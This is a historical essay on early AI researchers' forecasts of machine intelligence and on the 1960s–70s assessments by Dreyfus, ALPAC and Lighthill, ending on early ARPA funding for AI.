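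Simon called these very strong assertions and warned that there were still very few successful programs to support them. One was the Logic Theorist. Another, by Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen, learned to tell the letters O and A apart. A manufacturer had a computer that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications. One program played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music that, according to a judge he considered competent, was aesthetically interesting.

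Simon based the four predictions on these programs and on how fast research was moving. The music prediction stayed closest to its evidence, since one judge already liked the ILLIAC's work. For chess, he expected programs to go from the rudiments to the world championship in ten years, unless the rules barred computers from competing. The theorem had to be new and important, whereas the Logic Theorist had proved theorems already in *Principia*. The psychology prediction depended on psychologists' choices as well as on what computers could do. Only the chess prediction had a clear test. People could argue indefinitely about whether a theorem was important or whether critics valued a piece of music highly enough.

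Chess also mattered to early researchers as a possible source of general principles. In a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled that the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. They thought they could find these in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other subjects. A champion chess program would therefore have been evidence of progress towards general intelligence, but only weak evidence if chess turned out to need methods of its own.

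The most ambitious sentence in the talk has no deadline. Simon said that machines already existed that could think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had handled. This is close to a forecast of human-level AI. Muehlhauser finds it unclear what Simon meant, but thinks it sounds as if Simon expected such machines within a few decades, especially since he also made predictions for the next ten years.

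Simon never disowned the four predictions. In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, asked him by email where he had published the one about chess. Simon gave the reference in his reply, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), and added that the predictions had nothing to do with the Turing test. He regarded them as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons.

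He did not explain what he counted as success, beyond advising Rapaport to read the whole article. He can't have meant the chess deadline, because IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, thirty years late. Perhaps he meant that the predictions pointed in the right direction, or that they were reasonable given the evidence in 1957. Either view is defensible, but the ten-year deadline was still wrong.

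### Simon's twenty years

Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do" is among the most quoted. He made it while discussing which jobs people would have in 1980, and Muehlhauser quotes the surrounding passage. Simon expected work to be divided by comparative advantage. Machines would take the tasks where their advantage over people was largest, and people would keep the tasks where it was smallest.

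Simon thought people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in physical work in rough environments, such as operating earth-moving equipment. He also listed some kinds of "nonprogrammed" problem-solving, which follows no set procedure, and face-to-face services. He expected people to be "somewhat less involved" in an organisation's day-to-day work and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that did it. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

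The historian Thomas Haigh is harsher in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. He writes that early AI researchers "consistently and spectacularly overestimated" how far their methods could reproduce general human thought, and he supports this with other lines that Simon wrote in 1960. Simon expected that in much less than 25 years it would be technically possible to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations." He expected machines to match the brain's abilities in problem-solving and handling information within the next decade. He also predicted that as machines replaced professionals, more of the working population would be "mahouts [elephant drivers] and wheelbarrow pushers" and fewer would be scientists and executives.

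Haigh has the better case on what Simon thought machines would be able to do. People can have a comparative advantage in some work without being better than machines at any of it. Suppose a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and digs ditches twice as fast. If there are too few machines for all the work, it makes sense to use them for the accounts and have people dig the ditches, even though the machines dig faster. Simon drew this distinction himself when he wrote that "technologically" machines would be able to do any work, but "economically" people would keep an advantage in some of it. His passage on jobs therefore does not narrow his claim about what machines would be able to do.

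Muehlhauser's context does make clear that Simon did not expect machines to have taken over all work by 1980, as the famous line alone might suggest. The remark about mahouts is a more colourful version of the same forecast, with people moving towards physical work. But if machines were going to match the brain at problem-solving by 1970, it is odd that Simon listed some problem-solving among the things people would still do in 1980. He may have been thinking only of relative cost, or he may not have believed the stronger claim as literally as he wrote it.

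### Minsky and the *Life* article

Minsky was 33 when he wrote in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He thought Simon and his colleagues agreed. The word "may" makes this a cautious statement, and a lifetime is a long deadline. (Minsky died in 2016.)

In a panel discussion published about the same time, Minsky took the Dartmouth group's confidence in existing computers much further. He thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. He was willing to bet that the same computer, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than people do. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a Samsung Galaxy S6, a 2015 smartphone, is 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.

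By 1967 he had dropped the "may" and wrote that he was convinced few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm within a generation, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he expected this by some time between 1992 and 1997. This is the clearest dated forecast of human-level AI that can be firmly attributed to any of the four, although "few" and "substantially" are imprecise.

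On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine attributed a much bolder prediction to Minsky. In "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", Brad Darrach reported Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level within months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. Darrach wrote that he had checked this with other researchers, many of whom thought it a little wishful and commonly said it would take fifteen years.

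Minsky denied having said it. Pamela McCorduck's and Daniel Crevier's histories of AI, which Muehlhauser consulted, report that he wrote a rebuttal when the article came out, so his denial was not a later attempt to improve his record. In an interview published in 1997, he again called the quotation "made up".

Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, also complained about the article. He told McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, but Raphael said Darrach never saw it move because the laboratory was changing computers during his visit. The article also contains mistakes that anyone can check. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could work on the moon for months without instructions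 from Earth, but according to Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky may still have said something of the kind. He and Raphael had reason to distance themselves from an embarrassing article, and Muehlhauser could not find a copy of the rebuttal. But the quotation should not count as one of his forecasts, because it depends on the word of a reporter who was careless with facts and, if Raphael is right, invented scenes. It also conflicts with what Minsky had published three years earlier, when he allowed a generation for most of the same achievement.

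Minsky's account of what he believed around 1970 is not much more reliable. In the 1997 interview he said that he had believed in "realism", and illustrated this with McCarthy's remark that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. The earliest report Muehlhauser found of Minsky repeating that remark is from 1981, and the remark seems less confident than Minsky was in 1967, when he was "convinced".

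### Researchers who expected slower progress

The remark goes back at least to 1977, when McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. He said one wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and he believed it would take "five to 500 years". A range that wide is almost a refusal to forecast, but he had a reason for it. If progress depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, the amount of work done so far is little help in predicting when they will arrive.

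McCarthy was probably less cautious earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, a goal Moravec said had been plausible at the time. Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's early expectations were similar to Simon's and Minsky's.

Claude Shannon had doubts much sooner. In the panel discussion where Minsky offered his bets, Shannon described a chart by his friend Ed Moore, a mathematician, that arranged computer scientists in a line from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who thought computers were already close to thinking. Moore had put Shannon just on the believers' side of the middle.

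Shannon accepted that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it. But he added that this argument doesn't cover speed, and that one machine usually runs much more slowly when it imitates another. His more serious reservation was that programmers can only make a computer imitate something they can describe exactly and completely, and nobody could describe the brain that way. The Dartmouth conjecture, which he had signed six years earlier, held that such descriptions are possible in principle.

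Shannon also questioned whether existing computers were the right kind of machine. They performed one small operation at a time, and a single wrong connection usually caused errors. The brain seemed to do many things at once and to survive the failure of many parts. He suggested that recognising patterns or translating languages efficiently might require a different type of computer, in which large groups of components would perform each function together and no single component would have an easily described job. He thought such a computer might be very difficult to invent.

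In 1963 Shannon surveyed the field again and made separate forecasts for different methods. He expected remarkable advances from heuristic programs over the next ten or twenty years. He thought neural network research was important in the long run, but expected nothing spectacular from it for a decade or two without a breakthrough in understanding the brain. First-rate translation would require some primitive notion of meaning, which he called a formidable step. He thought the problem of machines becoming smarter than people and taking over was a long way off and might never arise.

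Shannon qualified his pessimism in the same article by warning that forecasts of technology are usually too conservative, because people extend past progress in a straight line when it tends to grow exponentially. Muehlhauser considers Shannon's expectations reasonable in hindsight. He also points out that Shannon's reputation was probably higher at the time than Simon's or Minsky's, so a careful outsider in the early 1960s would have had good reason to listen to him.

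At least one listener in 1961, John Pierce, was skeptical. Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, had opened the discussion with a lecture on the limits of current programs, after admitting that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his general picture was almost completely false because it assumed that computers would stay as they were. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered his bets, Pierce asked how long everyone would have to wait, and whether he would live to see the result. The question was fair because Minsky's bets had no dates, so he could never lose them.

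The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was cautious in a more practical way. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) proposes a partnership in which people set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers do the routine work in between. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem-solving of military significance. He reckoned this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Simon gave the same date for a much stronger claim. Licklider's plan made sense even if nobody knew when the partnership would end.

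### What larger groups expected

Most early publications on AI contain no forecast of when human-level machines might arrive. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write about timing, in which case the published forecasts make the field look more optimistic than it was. Asking a group of people the same question reduces this problem, and researchers did so at least twice.

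The earlier exercise took place at the RAND Corporation. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the Delphi method, which replaces a meeting with a series of questionnaires. Experts answer separately. The organisers then send them a summary of everyone's answers, with reasons for some of the unusual ones, and ask them to answer again. The aim is to let people learn from each other's arguments without deferring to whoever is most eminent or most persuasive. Six panels, on subjects from automation to the prevention of war, each answered four questionnaires about two months apart.

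Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The answers were so scattered that the upper quartile was "never", so at least a quarter of the panel did not expect it to happen. Gordon and Helmer thought the wording was partly to blame, and instead asked about a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. In the last round they explained that "understand" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams.

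| Question | Median date | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| IQ above 150, as first worded | 1995 | 1985 to 2025 |
| IQ above 150, with the explanation | 1990 | 1984 to 2000 |

Gordon and Helmer presented these figures as an example of how clearer wording can produce agreement. That is fair for the last two rounds, but the largest change replaced one question with another. A machine could score 150 on a printed test without being a more significant intelligence than the people around it. The 1990 date is therefore a forecast about a test, made by people who had disagreed widely about the larger question.

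Each date is the year by which a respondent thought the event had an even chance of happening. Some panels also had to name a year by which they were 90% confident it would happen, and on average this was 1.8 times as far away. For a median of 1990, that ratio puts the 90% date at about 2011. So the typical respondent was probably much less sure of 1990 than the single figure suggests.

The respondents were not AI specialists either. Of about 150 people approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and about half of them were RAND staff or consultants. The largest groups were engineers and physical scientists, and the outsiders included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Gordon and Helmer admitted that guesses by less informed people had diluted the experts' answers, and they did not claim that the predictions were reliable. In RAND's later retrospective,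 *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman notes that one participant expected people to breed superintelligent apes and cetaceans for menial work.

For the other survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated in 1972 when computers would have intelligence at the adult human level. The Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie published the results in 1973. According to Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Almost three-quarters thought it would take until at least 1992.

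The respondents apparently did not have to say how confident they were, so someone who answered "20 to 50 years" might have been nearly certain of it or might have considered it slightly better than a guess. Some respondents may also have been more hopeful ten years earlier, because several projects had run into serious trouble by 1972. Muehlhauser found no earlier survey of AI researchers, so nobody knows how many of them agreed with Simon in 1960.

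## How critics and sponsors judged the work

By the mid-1960s some of the founders' deadlines were close, and governments had spent millions of dollars on the research. Between 1964 and 1972 RAND, three US government agencies and Britain's Science Research Council commissioned assessments, which were carried out by a philosopher, a committee and a specialist in fluid dynamics respectively. All three assessors reached unfavourable conclusions, but they judged the work by different standards.

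### Dreyfus's argument

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT. His brother Stuart was a computer specialist at RAND, which hired Hubert through him as a consultant to evaluate the work of Newell and Simon (Brey 2001). Hubert gave an informal talk there in August 1964, and RAND circulated a written version the next year with a notice that the opinions were his own.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared researchers' published results in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition with their own expectations. He mostly found early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Newell, Shaw and Simon had announced a chess program in 1958, but in its last official game, in October 1960, it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Gelernter, whose geometry program had done well, wrote in 1960 that almost no expert would deny that machines would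 be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no such machine had appeared by 1963. In 1957 a translation researcher expected that in about two years a device would be able to read a whole printed page at a glance. In 1959 Bar-Hillel, who collected failed predictions, gave five years as the best estimate for a reliable print reader, and in 1963 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard still saw no versatile one coming.

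Dreyfus considered two explanations for this pattern. Progress might get harder along a continuous path, as acceleration does near the speed of light, or the path might not lead to the goal at all. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited a leading anthology of AI papers, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, Dreyfus wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon.

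This mistake is now known as the first-step fallacy, the assumption that success on a simple case is the first step on a continuous path to the full goal. Dreyfus later used the name and credited it to Bar-Hillel. It differs slightly from Bar-Hillel's 80% fallacy, which is underestimating the work that remains. With the first-step fallacy, more of the same work may never be enough.

A program that proves easy theorems might still turn out to be a first step toward machine intelligence, even if it is a fallacy to infer this from its success. To show that it was not, Dreyfus had to explain why methods that worked on easy problems would fail on hard ones. He argued that people avoid the difficulties that defeat programs because they think in ways that had no equivalent in the programs.

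Dreyfus took his chess example from a transcript that Newell and Simon had published of a player thinking aloud. The player begins, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then works through possible moves one at a time, which Dreyfus called "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon believed that people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus concluded that the player could not have found the undefended rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders. He thought that cues from all over the board, on the fringes of the player's consciousness, had drawn the player's attention to it. He considered whether the player had instead searched very fast without being aware of it, but found it hard to see why the player would then switch to a slow, conscious search halfway through.

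Problem solving also seemed to require a sense of what matters. Newell and Simon listed five discrepancies between how a person and the General Problem Solver solved a logic problem. In one, the person went back to correct an earlier step, and nothing in the program corresponded to this. They suggested giving the program hindsight about its past actions. Dreyfus objected that a program that rechecked every past step at each stage would be hopelessly slow, so the person must have known which step to look at. A related program that made plans relied on Newell, Shaw and Simon to sort the permitted rules into eight essential and four inessential ones.

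Dreyfus thought that outside formal problems the difficulty became one of principle. Someone betting on a horse can usually get by with its age, jockey and past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may just have quarrelled with the owner. A program that checks every such fact will never finish, and one that leaves them out will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Language poses a similar problem because the meaning of each word depends on the words around it, whose meanings also depend on context. People cope by making each meaning only as precise as they need at the time. Dreyfus believed that a digital computer could not resolve any one ambiguity until it had resolved all the others.

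He sorted intelligent activities into four areas:

| Area | Examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, memorising nonsense syllables | Good |
| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses, checkers, elementary logic | Good |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, go, difficult proofs | Slight |
| Non-formal activity | Ordinary language, riddles, everyday problems | None |

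He thought researchers had wrongly taken their success with word lists and elementary logic as evidence that they would succeed with chess and conversation. He compared them to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. He recommended that people and computers work together. In chess, for example, a player would pick out the interesting part of the board and a computer would work through the possible moves.

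Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer with enough time and memory could in principle solve the physical equations that describe a brain. But nobody knew those equations, and he expected that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. The theoretical possibility therefore gave researchers no practical reason for confidence.

### The researchers' answers and Muehlhauser's verdict

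Newell and Simon vigorously criticised Dreyfus's paper. The fullest surviving reply is *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), an unfinished memo by Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT. Papert accused Dreyfus of getting almost all his facts wrong and of treating the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking the items one by one. Programmers knew much faster methods. If the list is alphabetical, a program can find one name among a million in about twenty comparisons by repeatedly halving the range.

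Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Even if the machines of the first decade couldn't do a task, one with a thousand or a million times their capacity might. He was right about chess, where Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by counting out, at roughly 200 million positions a second, without anything much like a player's fringe consciousness. Papert was also right that people's impressions of their own thinking are a poor guide to how a machine must work. He pointed out that he saw the blue sky as continuous, although his retina was a mosaic of separate cells.

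Papert's answer on the slowdown is weaker. He asked how Dreyfus had measured stagnation, and noted that a machine had beaten Dreyfus at chess while his paper was in press. He also argued that a maturing science naturally turns from building whole systems to technical problems, as aviation had, and that an amateur may mistake this for stagnation. But aviation engineers could specialise because aeroplanes already flew, whereas AI researchers had no generally intelligent machine to refine. Their move to narrower problems could equally have meant that the original plan wasn't working.

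Histories of AI disagree about who won this exchange. After reading the paper, Muehlhauser concluded that Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He found that AI researchers hardly replied and often misrepresented Dreyfus when they did. He suspects he would have found the argument compelling at the time, but admits he can't be sure because he read it knowing what happened over the next fifty years. He also criticises Dreyfus for using "digital computer" loosely, often to mean one programmed with the symbolic methods of the day.

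That reading makes the argument easier to defend, but it doesn't fit everything Dreyfus wrote. In his conclusion, he looked forward to "non-digital automata" and said that nobody could yet do anything directly towards building intelligent machines. He was wrong about the hardware, since present-day language models run on digital computers and handle ambiguous sentences. He was much closer to the truth about programs whose makers wrote out the relevant facts and rules in advance.

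Dreyfus's 1965 argument has little bearing on neural networks that learn, and his bibliography doesn't include Rosenblatt's work. In a later essay, he and his brother contrasted a school that used logic and modeled intelligence as problem solving with one that used statistics and modeled it as learning. The 1965 paper targeted the logic school. Dreyfus assumed that a digital computer had to work either from explicit descriptions of human thinking or from the physics of the brain. A trained network does neither, because it learns from examples and nobody has to list the facts it will need. In 1965 he could reasonably have doubted that this would work on a large scale, but he gave no argument that it could not.

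### ALPAC and the cost of translation

The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation were paying for research on machine translation and wanted to know whether to continue. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) for them. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had told McCarthy in 1961 that he was not at all converted, chaired it. The members included linguists and two people with direct experience of translation research, David Hays of RAND and Oettinger of Harvard. Oettinger had written in 1963, as Dreyfus noted, that the outlook was grim for anyone still hoping for fully automatic high-quality translation. Dreyfus also cited an estimate that five government agencies had spent about $16 million on the research in ten years.

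The committee compared machines with the human translators the government could hire instead. It reported in 1966 that there was no shortage of translators, and that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and about twice as expensive. Machine translation could be slower because a person had to correct the output. When the Georgetown project used such corrections to produce useful translations, the work took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

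The committee also printed samples of recent machine output and invited readers to compare them with the 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration. The older sentences were easier to read, but they had been chosen to suit the program, while the later programs were translating ordinary scientific text, so the comparison did not mean that the programs had got worse. The episode is a good example of the first-step fallacy, since people could learn very little from the 1954 success about how a program would do on unselected text.

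The committee defined "machine translation" as a process that turned a text into a useful translation with no human translating or editing. By this definition, no machine had ever translated general scientific text, and the committee saw no immediate prospect of it. But it did not argue, as Dreyfus did, that digital computers were the wrong kind of machine.

The report recommended that the government support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, without expecting quick practical returns. Separately, it recommended work on making human translation faster, cheaper and better, including with mechanical aids such as automatic dictionaries. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the US government then cancelled all its funding for machine translation projects.

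ALPAC's standard suited the customers it was advising, who mostly wanted accurate English versions of Russian documents. Other readers might have judged machine translation differently. In 1963 Shannon thought it was poor and full of errors but might already be good enough to give a reader the general idea. Someone who wanted only that, and could not afford a translator, might not have minded that a person could do better.

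### Lighthill's three categories

The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Edinburgh, one of the two main centres, was also pressing for an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for an outsider's view. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid dynamics who had recently become interested in biology. He spent two months reading the literature and consulting researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it the next year with four responses, so the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) includes disagreements among its contributors.

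Lighthill sorted the research by its purpose:

- Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print, assembling products or working out the structure of chemicals.
- Category C, computer-based study of the central nervous system, aimed to explain how people and animals perceive, remember and use language.
- Category B was the bridge between them, and he identified it with building robots. He used "robot" for any device or program that imitates human abilities without doing a useful job, so the category included chess programs.

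He judged automation against ordinary engineering, and brain research by its contribution to psychology and biology. He thought both had fallen short of expectations but had produced respectable results. One of the best was Dendral, a program that inferred the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. But ordinary engineers had set a high standard. A British company had built an automatic landing system that outperformed human pilots, and regulators had insisted on a failure rate below one in ten million.

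Lighthill thought category B was worth funding only if it helped the other two, and he did not think it did. He also found its own results discouraging. Robots needed a lot of computing time just to tell everyday objects apart, and engineers had found it very hard to coordinate a mechanical eye and hand. After 25 years of research, the best chess programs played about as well as an English county club player. He speculated that men might build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth, but called the idea highly uncertain.

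Lighthill thought the main general cause of the disappointments was failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion, which gets worse as a program has more facts to draw on. Researchers could avoid this by building in detailed human knowledge of one subject, as they had with Dendral. But then, he argued, much of the intelligence came from people. In a chess program, people worked out how to evaluate a position, and the computer added mainly speed and reliability. On this argument, the success of specialised programs gave little reason to expect general intelligence.

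The program that most challenged Lighthill's criticism was Terry Winograd's at MIT, which could discuss and move toy blocks in response to ordinary English. Lighthill admired it and thought it had changed the study of how people use language. It worked in a microworld, an artificial setting small enough for a programmer to supply all the relevant facts. Even there, it conversed slowly on a large computer. Lighthill argued that extending its methods to a much wider range of subjects would be "opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

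Lighthill expected AI to split up over the next 25 years, with automation moving closer to engineering and brain research to psychology and biology. Other scientists had written to him predicting general human-scale intelligence in the 1980s and machines beyond human intelligence by 2000, and he rejected both predictions. He correctly expected that no highly general learning system with a large store of knowledge would be built in the twentieth century, and he declined to speculate about anything later. But the combinatorial explosion was not proof that such a system was impossible, because nobody knew how much search better methods could avoid.

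### What the researchers replied

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, replied in the same volume that Lighthill had misunderstood category B. He wrote that the B should stand for basic research because the work investigated what kinds of mechanism could produce intelligent behaviour. Its researchers were not under pressure to automate a task, which can justify a dull solution that involves no intelligence, and they did not have to reproduce the limitations of an actual brain, such as its ability to hold only about seven items in short-term memory. Robots were useful for this research because they had to deal with the real world, where shadows and uneven lighting caused difficulties that researchers had overlooked when they prepared the input themselves.

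Sutherland also objected that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that a program that merely ground through huge searches would have been scientifically uninteresting. He thought nobody could yet say how far programs would get with better rules of thumb. But he judged much of Britain's work to be about seven years behind that of the leading American laboratories.

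Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, objected to Lighthill's procedure as well as his argument. Lighthill's acknowledgements named McCarthy, Minsky and other leading Americans, but according to Michie, Lighthill had only read their papers and had not asked their opinions. Michie also asked whether the remarks about robots applied to British work and, if so, why Lighthill had not asked to see Edinburgh's robot when he visited. Readers could not tell whether the remarks applied to British work, because the published survey left out all of Lighthill's specific comments on British research.

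Michie made the scientific argument by analogy with wind tunnels. Aircraft designers and people who study bird flight share a body of theory, aerodynamics. A wind tunnel is equipment for testing that theory, and it would be odd to call building wind tunnels the link between the two subjects. Robots, he argued, were likewise equipment for testing a theory of intelligence. He admitted that this theory was still primitive. That is a serious difference, because by 1973 engineers could already use aerodynamics to design aircraft.

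The other two responses were more favourable to Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with him. He argued that many techniques that researchers credited to AI had come from elsewhere, and he called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed set of activities. But he warned that it would be equally disastrous to deny AI all support or to give it privileged access to money. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had worked alongside Michie at Edinburgh, agreed that robots were hard to justify as technology and thought AI's main value lay in explaining human thought. The Royal Society archivist Bushell puts him "firmly on Lighthill's side". But Longuet-Higgins sympathised with Sutherland's position on category B, because he thought some general problems kept coming up in the study of thought.

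In June 1973 the BBC recorded a debate at the Royal Institution in London on whether the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Lighthill argued that it was. Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory, who had helped set up the Edinburgh department, spoke against him. McCarthy could now answer Lighthill in person, which he had not been able to do while Lighthill was writing his report.

McCarthy (1974), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, thought Lighthill's categories had no place for AI's main scientific aim, which was to study information and problem solving independently of applications and of how animals or people do it. He argued that the methods a problem requires depend more on the problem than on who is solving it. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. He also thought the landing system was a poor comparison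 because radio signals guided it to a straight runway that was guaranteed to be clear. AI would be needed to land on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows on it.

McCarthy accepted that successful programs needed detailed knowledge, but did not see why this should be a disappointment. Finding ways to represent knowledge in a computer was one of the field's central problems, and he thought researchers had to make progress on it before programs could learn much for themselves. He also corrected Lighthill on chess. Experiments had shown that programs usually went wrong by failing to examine a line of play, and less often by misjudging the final position. In 1968 McCarthy had bet £250 that a computer would beat the international master David Levy in a match within ten years, and he lost the bet when Levy won in 1978.

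McCarthy wrote that "Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed", but he also criticized the field himself. He said too many researchers had the "look ma, no hands" disease of publishing a paper to announce that a computer had done something new without explaining how or why. Others had invented a supposedly general method, such as the General Problem Solver, and predicted dates on the assumption that it would work. He judged the field only moderately successful, with progress perhaps faster than in most social sciences and slower than in many physical sciences. He therefore disagreed with Lighthill less about how much AI had achieved than about whether its own questions were worth pursuing.

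### How independent was Lighthill?

Lighthill presented his survey as an independent and highly personal view. The historian Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the Science Research Council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer about the survey's direction. Bushell calls the report's independence "a matter of some debate". He describes the guidance as quite a strong steer about what the council expected Lighthill to find, and says the council was worried about the cost of American computers.

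Agar also argues that the criticisms reflected a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research is closely tied to solving practical problems. This makes it less likely that the council talked him into a conclusion he did not believe, though the council could still have influenced the outcome by choosing him. The principle also explains why his categories were so unfavourable to category B. A mathematician who thought research should be tied to an application or an established science would naturally see work tied to neither as a bridge between the two, and judge it by what it contributed to them.

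The people who answered Lighthill also had interests at stake. Michie was defending his own laboratory, and both he and Sutherland recommended buying the American computer in their replies. Longuet-Higgins had worked in a department troubled by disputes over administration and access to equipment, and Edinburgh had considered moving his group out of it. These interests are a reason to give less weight to anyone's general impression of the field. They matter much less for claims that others could check, such as the standard of chess programs or the small range of subjects that Winograd's program could discuss.

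### Three standards

The assessors and their critics judged the work by at least three standards: practical use, scientific insight and progress towards general intelligence. The same piece of work could do well on one standard and badly on another.

| Work | Practical use | Scientific insight | Progress towards general intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing | High | Little about intelligence | None intended |
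| Machine translation up to 1966 | Poor value | Showed how complex grammar and meaning are | Little |
| Dendral | High in its field | Showed the value of specialised knowledge | Disputed |
| Winograd's program | None | Influenced theories of how people use language | Disputed |

ALPAC judged machine translation mainly by its practical use. This standard was the easiest to apply, because the committee could compare prices, delivery times and errors, but it was also the least informative about human-level AI. Researchers could learn something about language even from a translation program that was a bad purchase in 1966, so the committee could criticise the translations while recommending funding for the linguistics.

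Lighthill judged automation by its practical value and brain research by its scientific value, and he did not accept that the work between them had a scientific purpose of its own. Sutherland, Michie and McCarthy had good reason to object. A science of intelligence in general is a coherent aim even if it has produced few results, just as it made sense to study flight before anyone flew. Their objection established that the subject deserved to be judged on its own terms, but not that the work was going well or that Britain should fund it ahead of other research.

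Dreyfus was mainly concerned with progress towards general intelligence, which nobody had a good way to measure. He could show that the researchers had missed their own targets, but not how far they were from the goal. Their programs did more each year, though they could not show that this was leading to general intelligence. McCarthy came close to admitting this when he discussed what chess programs still lacked. He could not see how to set a date by which failure to solve that problem would make AI as a whole a disappointment.

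## What happened to funding, and whether there was a first AI winter

For most of the 1960s McCarthy did not need to set such a date, because his sponsor, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), did not ask for one. ARPA was part of the US Department of Defense, created in 1958 in response to alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik. In the 1970s it set stricter terms for its funding. Historians disagree about whether the field then went through an AI winter, a period of sharply reduced funding and interest.

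### One main sponsor

Before 1962, AI research was cheap and scattered. The Air Force paid for most of Newell and Simon's early work. McCarthy and Minsky started at MIT with a spoken agreement to supervise some graduate students in return for a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US government support for computing.

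In 1962 ARPA opened an Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) and put J. C. R. Licklider in charge, two years after he published his plan for a partnership between people and computers. The office's $15 million budget for 1965 far exceeded what other agencies spent on computing research. Most of its AI money went to MIT, Stanford and the Carnegie Institute of Technology (now Carnegie Mellon University). ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, Thomas Haigh writes in his Communications of the ACM column.

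IPTO did not send proposals to outside reviewers. According to the National Research Council, a manager with a good idea had to convince only the heads of IPTO and ARPA. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how this worked for Project MAC at MIT. Licklider helped a former MIT colleague develop the proposal, apparently reviewed it alone, and submitted it to ARPA's director for approval. A few years later he was back at MIT running the project. Its main purpose was time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, but about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget went to AI.

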